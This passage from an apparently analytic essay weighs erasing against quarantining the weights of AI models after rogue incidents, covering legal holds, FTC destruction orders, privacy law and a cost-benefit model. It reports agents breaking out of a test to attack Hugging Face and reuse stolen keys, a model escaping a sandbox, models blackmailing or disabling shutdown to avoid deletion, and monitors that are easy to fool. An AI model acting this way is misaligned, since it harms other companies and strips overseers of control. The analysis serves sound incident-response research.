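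A bigger gap is that the duty to preserve begins only when an order is issued. A company could discover an incident on Monday, erase the model on Tuesday and report it two weeks later without breaching this duty, although it might still breach a legal hold. The draft does not mention transcripts, earlier checkpoints or derivative models by name, and it sets no end date for preservation.

The bill might not have covered the OpenAI case. A covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", where red-teaming means attacking a system in a controlled environment to find its flaws. OpenAI's agents were taking a structured test when they broke out. But the text would also support a regulator who argued that the case was covered because the attack itself took place on Hugging Face's servers, which were not part of any test.

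The bill's definition of a covered company is also a difficulty, because the company must offer the technology to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. OpenAI never offered the main model to anyone. GPT-5.6 Sol was in public use, but a newly released model has no revenue from the year before unless the department treats successive versions as one technology. The department could change this definition by rule. The draft gives it no such power over the definition of a covered incident, so Congress would have to fix the testing exclusion.

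The draft's date, 13 July, helps explain the poor fit, because the agents were still inside Hugging Face's systems that day. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu nevertheless stated in *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) that the bill addresses the problems the incident caused. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the introduced version kept the testing exclusion.

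In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January, when unfinished bills lapse. Giella (2026) reports in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* that the Senate blocked a related proposal, the AI Emergency Button Act, in September. Lieu's chances may improve in the next Congress, when Democrats will control the House and he will hold the party's fourth-ranking post there.

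### Privacy rights and retention limits

Duties to delete come mostly from privacy law. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask a company to erase their personal data, and the company normally has a month to respond. It must also delete personal data once it no longer needs them, even if nobody asks. The regulation sets no standard retention period, so each company has to choose one and justify it.

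Legal rights to have personal data erased have exceptions that matter after an incident. Under the GDPR, a company can refuse to erase data it needs for legal claims. California's privacy law lets a company keep data it needs for security or to meet a legal obligation. The GDPR also allows restriction, which is roughly similar to quarantining weights, in that the company stores the data but mostly stops using them.

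Personal data can also survive in a model's weights, in passages the model has memorised. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, advised that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. It added that a regulator may be able to order a developer to erase a model trained on unlawfully processed data.

### Orders to destroy models

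The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has already obtained such orders. Three settlements show how they work:

| Company | What the FTC alleged | What the company had to destroy |
|---|---|---|
| Everalbum (2021) | It misled users of a photo app about face recognition and kept photos after they closed their accounts | Those users' photos and videos, face data taken without consent, and models built with users' face data |
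| WW International (2022) | Its weight-loss app collected children's data without proper parental consent | The children's data, and models built with them |
| Rite Aid (2023) | Its shops used face recognition that wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters | The images, and any data or models derived from them |

The orders cover models developed even partly from the data, so a company could not comply by deleting only the dataset. That wording could also apply to fine-tuned versions of a language model. Rite Aid also had to tell other companies that had received the images to delete them.

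The FTC relied mainly on written confirmation that the companies had complied. Everalbum's had to be sworn under penalty of perjury. The deletion clauses did not require an independent expert to inspect the companies' drives. Lying would expose the signer to prosecution, but the signer could still honestly overlook a forgotten backup.

Everalbum may have lost little by complying. The company, by then renamed Paravision, told reporters that its latest face-recognition model already used no data from the app's users.

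In the first two cases, the FTC required destruction because the companies had obtained or kept the data improperly. The Rite Aid case is closer to a rogue AI, since the main complaint was that using the system caused harm. Even there, the fault lay with the company's choices, and the software was not pursuing its own goals. These orders therefore offer little guidance on when a court would order a developer to destroy a model because it disobeyed its operators.

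An order to destroy a model can also leave time to save evidence. The FTC gave Rite Aid 45 days, and copying a few terabytes takes far less time than that. FTC orders often let a company keep material that another law or a pending lawsuit requires. A developer facing both an FTC order and a legal hold should therefore ask the FTC and the court to agree that it can keep a sealed copy before it erases anything.

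### When evidence contains personal data

In 2025 a US court had to choose between preserving a very large amount of personal data as evidence and letting it be deleted. The New York Times had sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had used its articles without permission. The newspaper and other publishers wanted ChatGPT conversations as evidence that ChatGPT reproduced their work, but OpenAI normally removed deleted conversations from its systems within 30 days.

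On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had requested deletion or a privacy law required it. The order covered ordinary ChatGPT accounts and most business use of OpenAI's API. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or customers whose contracts barred OpenAI from storing their data.

The publishers made a serious argument that people who used ChatGPT to get around a newspaper's paywall might be especially likely to delete their conversations, so the surviving logs could be misleading. OpenAI objected that the order covered huge numbers of people with no connection to the case and forced the company to break its promises to them. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June.

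OpenAI stored the logs separately and limited access to a small legal and security team. This reduced the risk to users, but a breach could still have exposed conversations they believed had been deleted. The order also put OpenAI in a difficult position in Europe, because under the GDPR a legal obligation excuses a company from erasing data only if the obligation comes from EU or member state law. OpenAI would have had to rely on the separate exception for legal claims.

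The two sides eventually agreed to end the blanket requirement. Wang approved the agreement on 9 October 2025. Under it, OpenAI no longer had to save newly deleted conversations as of 26 September, about four and a half months after the original order. OpenAI still had to retain the logs it had already saved and keep preserving data from accounts the publishers had identified.

The publishers then sought a sample of 20 million conversations. Wang ordered OpenAI to hand it over with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld that decision in January 2026. A sample suits a copyright case, where the question is often how frequently ChatGPT reproduced articles, but a sample used to investigate a rogue model could easily omit the one transcript that explains the incident.

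Investigators of a rogue AI usually know which model is involved and roughly when the incident began, so they can keep everything from that model and period and let routine deletion of other data continue. They may delete evidence this way if the dates are wrong, as they were for Anthropic, whose earliest incident came to light seven months after it happened.

Test transcripts are easier to keep than public conversations because they contain private messages from fewer people. They can still contain data the model stole. Hugging Face, for example, might reasonably want every copy of its private code destroyed. But the stolen files are also evidence of what the agents took. OpenAI could give the files to Hugging Face or a neutral expert, keep hashes of them, and delete its own copies once both companies' lawyers agreed.

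A legal hold suspends the duty to delete only while the company needs the evidence. When the hold on new ChatGPT conversations ended, OpenAI went back to deleting them within 30 days.

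## Choosing between erasure and preservation

A developer that is legally free to choose has to weigh the danger of keeping a stored model against what investigators could still learn from it. The arguments for erasing and for preserving both depend on assumptions that hold in only some incidents.

### The case for prompt erasure

The argument for erasing the weights quickly runs as follows:

1. Someone could run the stored model again.
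2. The harm could then be very large.
3. Quarantine can fail.
4. Erasing the weights removes the risk.

Haggstrom, in *On model weight preservation*, imagines a developer discovering, some time after releasing a model, that it is extremely dangerous, perhaps because it can design biological weapons or improve itself. Haggstrom wants data centres to be ready for this, with gasoline in the sprinklers. Keeping the weights might be unacceptably reckless, because an outsider could steal them, or the model or a related one could copy them out.

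A stored model could run again. Staff might start it by mistake, as OpenAI's late discovery that a checkpoint was still in use suggests. People with access can also leak weights. Meta began sharing its first LLaMA model with approved researchers in February 2023, and somebody posted the weights publicly within about a week.

A quarantined model is not running, so it would need a person or another model to load it. Another model might do so. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes a study of four AI companies, which concluded that their models could start small unauthorised deployments. David Rein, who tested Anthropic's defences from the inside, found unmonitored cloud jobs and monitors that were trivial to fool. Rein also found that the models were too bad at key steps to do meaningful damage yet, though the attack on Hugging Face makes that less reassuring.

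The size of the harm is harder to judge. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) grades losses of control by severity and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt). A "deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is hard to contain, while "strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as human extinction. The Hugging Face attack probably counts as a deviation, since the company cut the agents off within about two days after they first ran code on its servers.

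Models have also shown little sign so far of seeking power for its own sake. METR (2026) reported in June that agents routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish hard tasks, but it knew of none that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. This makes an accidental restart by staff somewhat less worrying, but it doesn't reduce the danger of theft, because a thief can give a skilled model a new goal.

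Quarantine can also fail, even if an outside body holds the weights. METR, an obvious candidate to hold a copy or a share of a key, disclosed two security incidents in August 2026. Attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models, and had later probed METR's public systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. The chance of failure depends heavily on how the developer stores the weights, because an encrypted copy on an unplugged drive is much harder to run than one on a research cluster. A 0.1% chance of failure each year adds up to about 1% over ten years and 5% over fifty.

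Erasing the known copies does not affect undiscovered copies, derivative models that inherited the fault, or similar models that the developer trains later. This makes the assumption that erasure removes the risk the weakest premise in the argument for erasure.

### The case for preservation

The argument for keeping the weights is shorter:

1. The developer must understand the cause to prevent a recurrence.
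2. Investigators need the weights to find the cause.
3. Quarantine is safe enough while they work.

*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post about investigating why models misbehave, explains why the cause matters. A model might delete the code that monitors it because it was confused, perhaps while trying to make a program run faster. In that case, a filter that holds destructive commands until a user approves them should be enough. If the model meant to escape oversight, it would find a way around the filter, and the developer would need stronger and more expensive controls. The post calls the first case a mistake and the second misalignment, and the deletion alone doesn't show which one occurred.

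Developers can fix some problems without knowing the motive. According to Redwood Research, the creators of the test behind the Hugging Face attack estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be broken using the specified weakness. The agents that started looking for ways to cheat were usually stuck on these impossible tasks. OpenAI could remove the tasks, and much of the temptation to cheat, without examining any weights. But that would not explain why the model responded to an impossible task by attacking another company, and the model might do something similar the next time it got stuck.

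Answering such questions often requires the weights. The post cites an experiment in which models blackmailed people after learning that they faced deletion. The prompt included an instruction to consider how their situation affected their ability to keep pursuing their goals. When the researchers removed that instruction, Claude Opus 4.1's blackmail rate fell from 86% to 18%. The original transcripts could have suggested that the instruction mattered, but the researchers had to rerun the model to measure its effect.

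A related model might serve as a substitute, but not a dependable one. Although the model that reused the stolen keys on 19 July belongs to the same family as Astra, OpenAI stresses that the two are distinct because they had different post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour.

The weights are also of limited use without the transcript and a snapshot of the files the model was working with. Even if both are preserved, outside services the model contacted may have changed since.

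A more serious objection is that locked weights provide no evidence until somebody is allowed to run them, as the outside investigators at OpenAI found. Their agreed scope also excluded how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder reports that METR has urged independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. If nobody is ever allowed to do one, the developer bears the risk of storing the model and learns little from it.

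The two arguments conflict mainly over whether quarantine is safe enough, which depends on what the developer would gain by taking the risk.

### A simple model

Some arithmetic can show how the considerations fit together. The figures here are illustrations, not estimates for any real model.

Let *p* be the chance that the known copy escapes quarantine and causes a disaster, and let *L* be the loss. Let *q* be the chance that a copy nobody found would cause the same loss anyway. If the two chances are independent, a developer that keeps the weights faces a total chance of *p* + *q* − *pq*. A developer that erases them still faces *q*. Erasing therefore lowers the chance by *p* − *pq*, and the expected gain is:

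*p* × *L* × (1 − *q*)

The developer should erase the copy if this gain is greater than *V*, the value of the evidence that erasure would destroy. The two cases below differ only in the quality of the quarantine.

| | Strong quarantine | Weak quarantine |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of escape (*p*) | 0.1% | 5% |
| Loss (*L*) | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Chance of the same loss from an unfound copy (*q*) | 10% | 10% |
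| Gain from erasing | $9 million | $450 million |
| Value of the evidence (*V*) | $50 million | $50 million |
| Better choice | Keep | Erase |

With these figures, erasure and preservation are equally good when the chance of escape is about 0.56%. A developer with weak storage could improve the storage until the chance falls below that level, instead of erasing the model.

Erasing the known copy achieves less as *q*, the chance of an unfound copy, rises. In the weak-quarantine case, erasing remains the better choice until *q* reaches 90%, as long as *V* stays at $50 million. But *V* may rise with *q*, because the retained copy helps responders study one that has escaped. If it let them prevent 5% of the $10 billion loss, perhaps by recognising the other copy sooner, the value of keeping it would rise by $500 million × *q*, and the break-even point would fall from 90% to 45%.

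Even if *L* is as large as human extinction, its size alone doesn't justify erasing the weights when *p* is tiny, because a large *L* also makes the evidence more valuable. If studying the model lowers the chance of a similar catastrophe from a later model by *r*, the evidence is worth at least *r* × *L*. *L* then cancels out, and the developer has to compare *p* × (1 − *q*) with *r*. In the strong-quarantine case, study would have to lower the later risk by just 0.09 percentage points to justify keeping the weights, though nobody can measure *r* that precisely.

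The case for erasing the weights gets stronger as investigators learn less from each further year of study. Suppose the 0.1% is a yearly chance, so storing the weights causes about $9 million a year in expected harm, and investigators learn $50 million worth in the first year and half as much in each later year. The fourth year of study is worth $6.25 million, less than the expected harm, so the developer should erase the weights after three years. The developer may have reason to wait longer, because better research tools might make an old model informative again and a premature erasure can't be reversed.

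The model assumes that two escaped copies do no more harm than one, which may be false if the second gets much better hardware. It also treats *p* and *q* as independent, although an intruder skilled enough to have taken one copy unnoticed might well be able to take another. The model is mainly useful for getting people to identify which number they disagree about.

### The options in between

A developer can lower *p* substantially while keeping the evidence. The options below are ordered roughly from easiest to hardest to undo. The 30-minute limit comes from OpenAI's new rules, and most of the other triggers are suggestions that follow from the arguments above.

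| Step | How to undo it | What would trigger it | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop running the model | Restart it | A severe alert that staff cannot rule out within 30 minutes | Staff on call |
| Disconnect its systems | Reconnect them and issue new credentials | Signs that it reached a system outside its task | Security lead |
| Quarantine the weights | Approve access again | Evidence of deliberate or repeated unauthorised actions | Senior safety and security managers |
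| Keep one copy and purge the rest | Copy the retained file back | A finished inventory and a tested copy | The same managers, with legal advice |
| Split the keys | Persuade enough custodians to agree | Storage for months, or doubts about insiders | The board and outside custodians |
| Erase after study | Retrain, with no guarantee of the same model | More study would be worth less than the risk of storage | The board and an independent reviewer |

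Stopping a model causes little enough disruption that suspicion can justify it. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff who receive a severe alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is also working on software that would end a test if nobody responds.

A developer can also return a paused model to use, which it could not do after erasing it. According to Axios, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that it had paused a pre-release model that had escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub, a code-sharing site. IT Brief New Zealand reports that OpenAI gave its staff limited access to a paused model again, under new controls that caught far more of its unwanted actions.

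Purging duplicates offers the best trade-off on the list. Suppose 20 copies are stored in different places, each with an independent 0.1% chance of escaping. The chance that at least one escapes is about 2%. Purging 19 of them reduces that chance to 0.1%, which removes 95% of the risk and none of the evidence in the weights. With the loss and the *q* in the table above, that reduction is worth about $169 million. Responders should first check the retained copy's hash and make sure that the copy loads, because if it is corrupted, the purge would destroy the only usable copies.

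Splitting the keys guards against a single dishonest insider and also helps with deadlines. A reader who commented on Haggstrom's essay proposed studying a dangerous model in an offline facility and setting a date for its permanent deletion. A deadline keeps a temporary quarantine from lasting forever through neglect. But a fixed date could arrive in the middle of an investigation, so it is safer for the custodians to review the case on that date and decide again whether to delete the model.

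### Who decides, and when

Published frameworks consistently recommend that responders settle these questions before an incident. Tech Policy Press (2024) describes a plan from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy in which developers choose triggers in advance and prepare a playbook that assigns each person a role. For a released model, the plan's measures start with blocking particular users and limiting how often people can query the model, then move on to switching off features and restricting its permitted uses. The plan reserves shutting the model down, or even deleting its components, for serious incidents that milder measures cannot manage.

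Gruetzemacher distinguishes accidents from adversaries. In an accident, such as AI systems interacting too fast for people to follow, nobody is working against the response, so an automatic circuit breaker can stop the systems and staff can reset it quickly. Stock exchanges similarly halt trading when prices crash. An AI that resists control calls for deliberate steps of rising severity, each needing approval from a higher level. Responders keep each step in place until they verify that the threat is gone. Both approaches suit the table, where the early steps can be automatic and the later ones need a named person's approval.

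Gruetzemacher also allows an AI to survive for a while if it cannot operate freely, which supports delaying erasure as long as containment holds.

Thresholds set from outside would make it harder for a company to justify not acting. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* summarises the reportable events in the draft AI Kill Switch Act, which include ten or more deaths, $100 million in damage, sabotage of a shutdown instruction, and a model hiding its abilities or actions from monitoring. Deaths or damage on that scale would come too late to be useful triggers for a pause, but they could reasonably require a company to bring in outside decision-makers. Sabotaging a shutdown is a good trigger for quarantine even if nobody has been harmed. Somani and colleagues recommend that developers also run regular exercises to test their escalation procedures.

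None of this makes clear who may erase a model. OpenAI plans to define who can, for example, pause activity, isolate systems, impose containment and approve restoration, but its examples do not include deletion.

The developer shouldn't decide alone whether to erase or preserve the model, because it may want to destroy embarrassing evidence against itself or keep an asset that cost tens of millions of dollars to train. A sensible arrangement would have technical investigators report what they know and how sure they are, lawyers check for legal holds, and the board decide with an independent reviewer who can object. OpenAI already has a board-level Safety and Security Committee that could take this on, though it would still need an outside reviewer. Neither the suspected model nor its close relatives should recommend the decision or carry it out.

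### If the model expects deletion

Some people worry that a policy of erasing suspected models would make them more dangerous. A model with almost any long-term goal has a reason to avoid deletion, because deletion would stop it from pursuing that goal. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* describes tests using fictional scenarios in which Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement, especially by a model that did not share its values. Claude strongly preferred ethical means, but it engaged in concerning misbehaviour when the test left it no other options.

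guive, in *Testing for Scheming with Model Deletion*, proposes to use this pressure as a test. If developers commit to deleting a model on a certain date, a model with long-term goals that conflict with human interests has to negotiate or try to escape before time runs out. Its attempt would reveal goals it had been hiding. The essay wants the commitment to allow some study before the deletion, and admits that this may weaken the test. A real incident would be a bad time to try it, because the same pressure that exposes a hidden goal could set off an escape that responders are not ready for.

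The evidence that models fear deletion is mixed. In the blackmail experiment described earlier, much of the behaviour depended on one instruction in the prompt. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* cites other researchers who found that sentences about self-preservation in a model's reasoning had a negligible effect on how often it resorted to blackmail. In another case, models working on mathematics problems disabled a shutdown mechanism, apparently because they were unsure whether the problems or the shutdown instruction took priority. They stopped doing this when researchers told them the shutdown instruction came first.

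Haggstrom objects to the argument for a different reason, saying that if people must choose their policies to avoid provoking an AI, they should not have built and deployed it. That is a good argument about what to build, but it is less helpful to a developer who already has such a model. A promise to keep every model, however it behaves, also creates an incentive problem, because it removes a penalty for misbehaving even though it gives a model less reason to hide or flee.

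Responders should stop a suspected rogue model before they discuss erasing it anywhere it could read, because a model that is not running cannot react. How their handling of the incident affects later models is more speculative. Later models may learn from published accounts how developers treated earlier ones, and they would probably have less reason to hide if those accounts showed careful investigation before deletion rather than erasure on suspicion.

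### The possible moral status of the model

Erasing the weights might also wrong the model itself, if it can be wronged. Nobody knows whether current models have experiences. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2022), the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman recommend storing enough information about the most advanced AIs to reconstruct them later, when people who understand such minds better could revive them and improve their existence. Keeping this information takes some storage, but erasing it would remove a chance to make amends if the AIs turn out to matter morally.

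Anthropic adopted a similar policy in November 2025, committing to preserve the weights of every model it releases publicly, and of every model it uses significantly inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons were that some models misbehave when they face replacement, users become attached to particular models, researchers can still learn from old ones, and, "most speculatively", retirement might affect a model's welfare.

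Anthropic also interviews models before retiring them and records their preferences, but doesn't promise to act on them. In a pilot, Claude Sonnet 3.6's responses were generally neutral about its retirement, but included requests that the company standardise the interviews and give more support to users who valued particular models. Claude Opus 3 became the first model to go through the full process when Anthropic retired it in January 2026, according to the company's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

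Some people think the idea is confused, including a sceptic quoted by the blog thezvi who calls current models "a stateless bag of floating point numbers" that people copy and kill off a billion times a day. One reply there is that people with severe amnesia are in a somewhat similar position, since they can't form lasting new memories either. The comparison suggests that a lack of memory doesn't settle whether a model has experiences, though it isn't evidence that one does. Erasing the last copy also differs from ending a conversation because it rules out every future run.

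Haggstrom takes the possibility of AI welfare seriously and agrees that Anthropic's reasons make a considerable case, but objects that its commitment has no stated exception for a model that proves extremely dangerous. Haggstrom argues that if such a model is plausible, Anthropic should not have made the promise. The company could answer that a sealed offline copy would honour the commitment, because it never promised to keep the weights easy to reach. That answer fails if even the sealed copy is too dangerous. An explicit exception with a named decision-maker would be better than breaking the promise in an emergency.

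The model's possible moral status is a reason to choose quarantine over erasure when the two are about equally safe. It matters much less when keeping the weights would put people's lives at substantial risk, because harm to people certainly matters, while harm to the model may not be real. Moral status can also be a reason to erase the weights, because if the model can suffer, a thief could run thousands of copies of it in terrible conditions.

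### A false alarm

A model can look dangerous without being dangerous. IT Brief New Zealand reports that an OpenAI model found many stuck processes on a machine and issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out. Issuing that command looks like sabotage, but it might have been a clumsy attempt to clear up.

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* collects ten cases of alarming behaviour that turned out to have a benign explanation. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, invented search results when testers slipped fake defamatory claims about Anthropic into the real results. The model seemed to be deceiving users to protect the company. A closer look suggested that it had taken the claims for an attempt to hijack its instructions, and its training had taught it to ignore such attempts.

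These cases show that a developer who erased a model at the first bad sign would sometimes destroy a sound one and never find out. They were chosen for the post to make a point, so they do not show what share of alarms are false. After erasing a sound model, the developer would have to pay for retraining, perhaps $83 million for the model in the earlier example, and the same misunderstanding could happen again. A pause might lose a few hours of work. Stix and colleagues also warn that "crying wolf" could make people sceptical of real losses of control.

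Preserved evidence can also correct judgements that were too lenient. Anthropic's first explanation of its own incidents was too favourable to its models, and it learned this partly by rerunning them.

### A confirmed escape

If responders know that a copy is running on somebody else's servers, and that copy can do all the harm the original could, *q* is close to 1 and erasing the original achieves almost nothing. The original is also most useful in this case, because responders can use it to recognise altered copies, predict what the escaped copy will try next, and test countermeasures before using them.

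This argument supports keeping one copy offline, not leaving the model on the developer's cluster. An escaped copy running on a few rented processors might do far more harm if it could also use thousands of the developer's processors. Responders should therefore purge the working copies, change every credential the model could have seen, and study the remaining copy on an isolated machine.

The argument weakens if the escaped copy is damaged, or if its new owners can't afford to run it. The original might then be the only fully working version, and *q* would be much lower than the escape alone suggests.

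### Theft by a hostile force

Erasing immediately makes the most sense when armed attackers are about to seize the building. If *p* rises to 90% and the other numbers stay the same, the gain from erasing is $8.1 billion, while the evidence destroyed is worth $50 million. The developer would lose that evidence even without erasing the weights, because the attackers would take it.

Erasure is for attackers who can carry the drives away. A hacker inside the network would probably need hours to copy the weights out, so cutting the connection may stop the theft without destroying anything.

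Even then, a developer loses little if it already keeps a sealed copy at a distant site under a separate key, because that copy survives when staff at the threatened site destroy the local one. The staff can cut the power, and shred the drives if there is time.

People destroy sensitive material badly when they have to improvise. In April 2001, a US Navy surveillance plane made an emergency landing in China after colliding with a fighter jet. The crew, who had not been properly trained in emergency destruction, attacked the equipment with an axe and poured hot coffee into it, but some of the secret material survived.

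The board would not have time to meet during an attack, so it should authorise particular staff in advance and require two of them to agree. They also need a way to confirm that the attack is real, because a suspected model, or a person with something to hide, could fake an alarm to get the evidence destroyed. If a tested copy is stored elsewhere, a developer deceived in this way would lose some time and a few drives.
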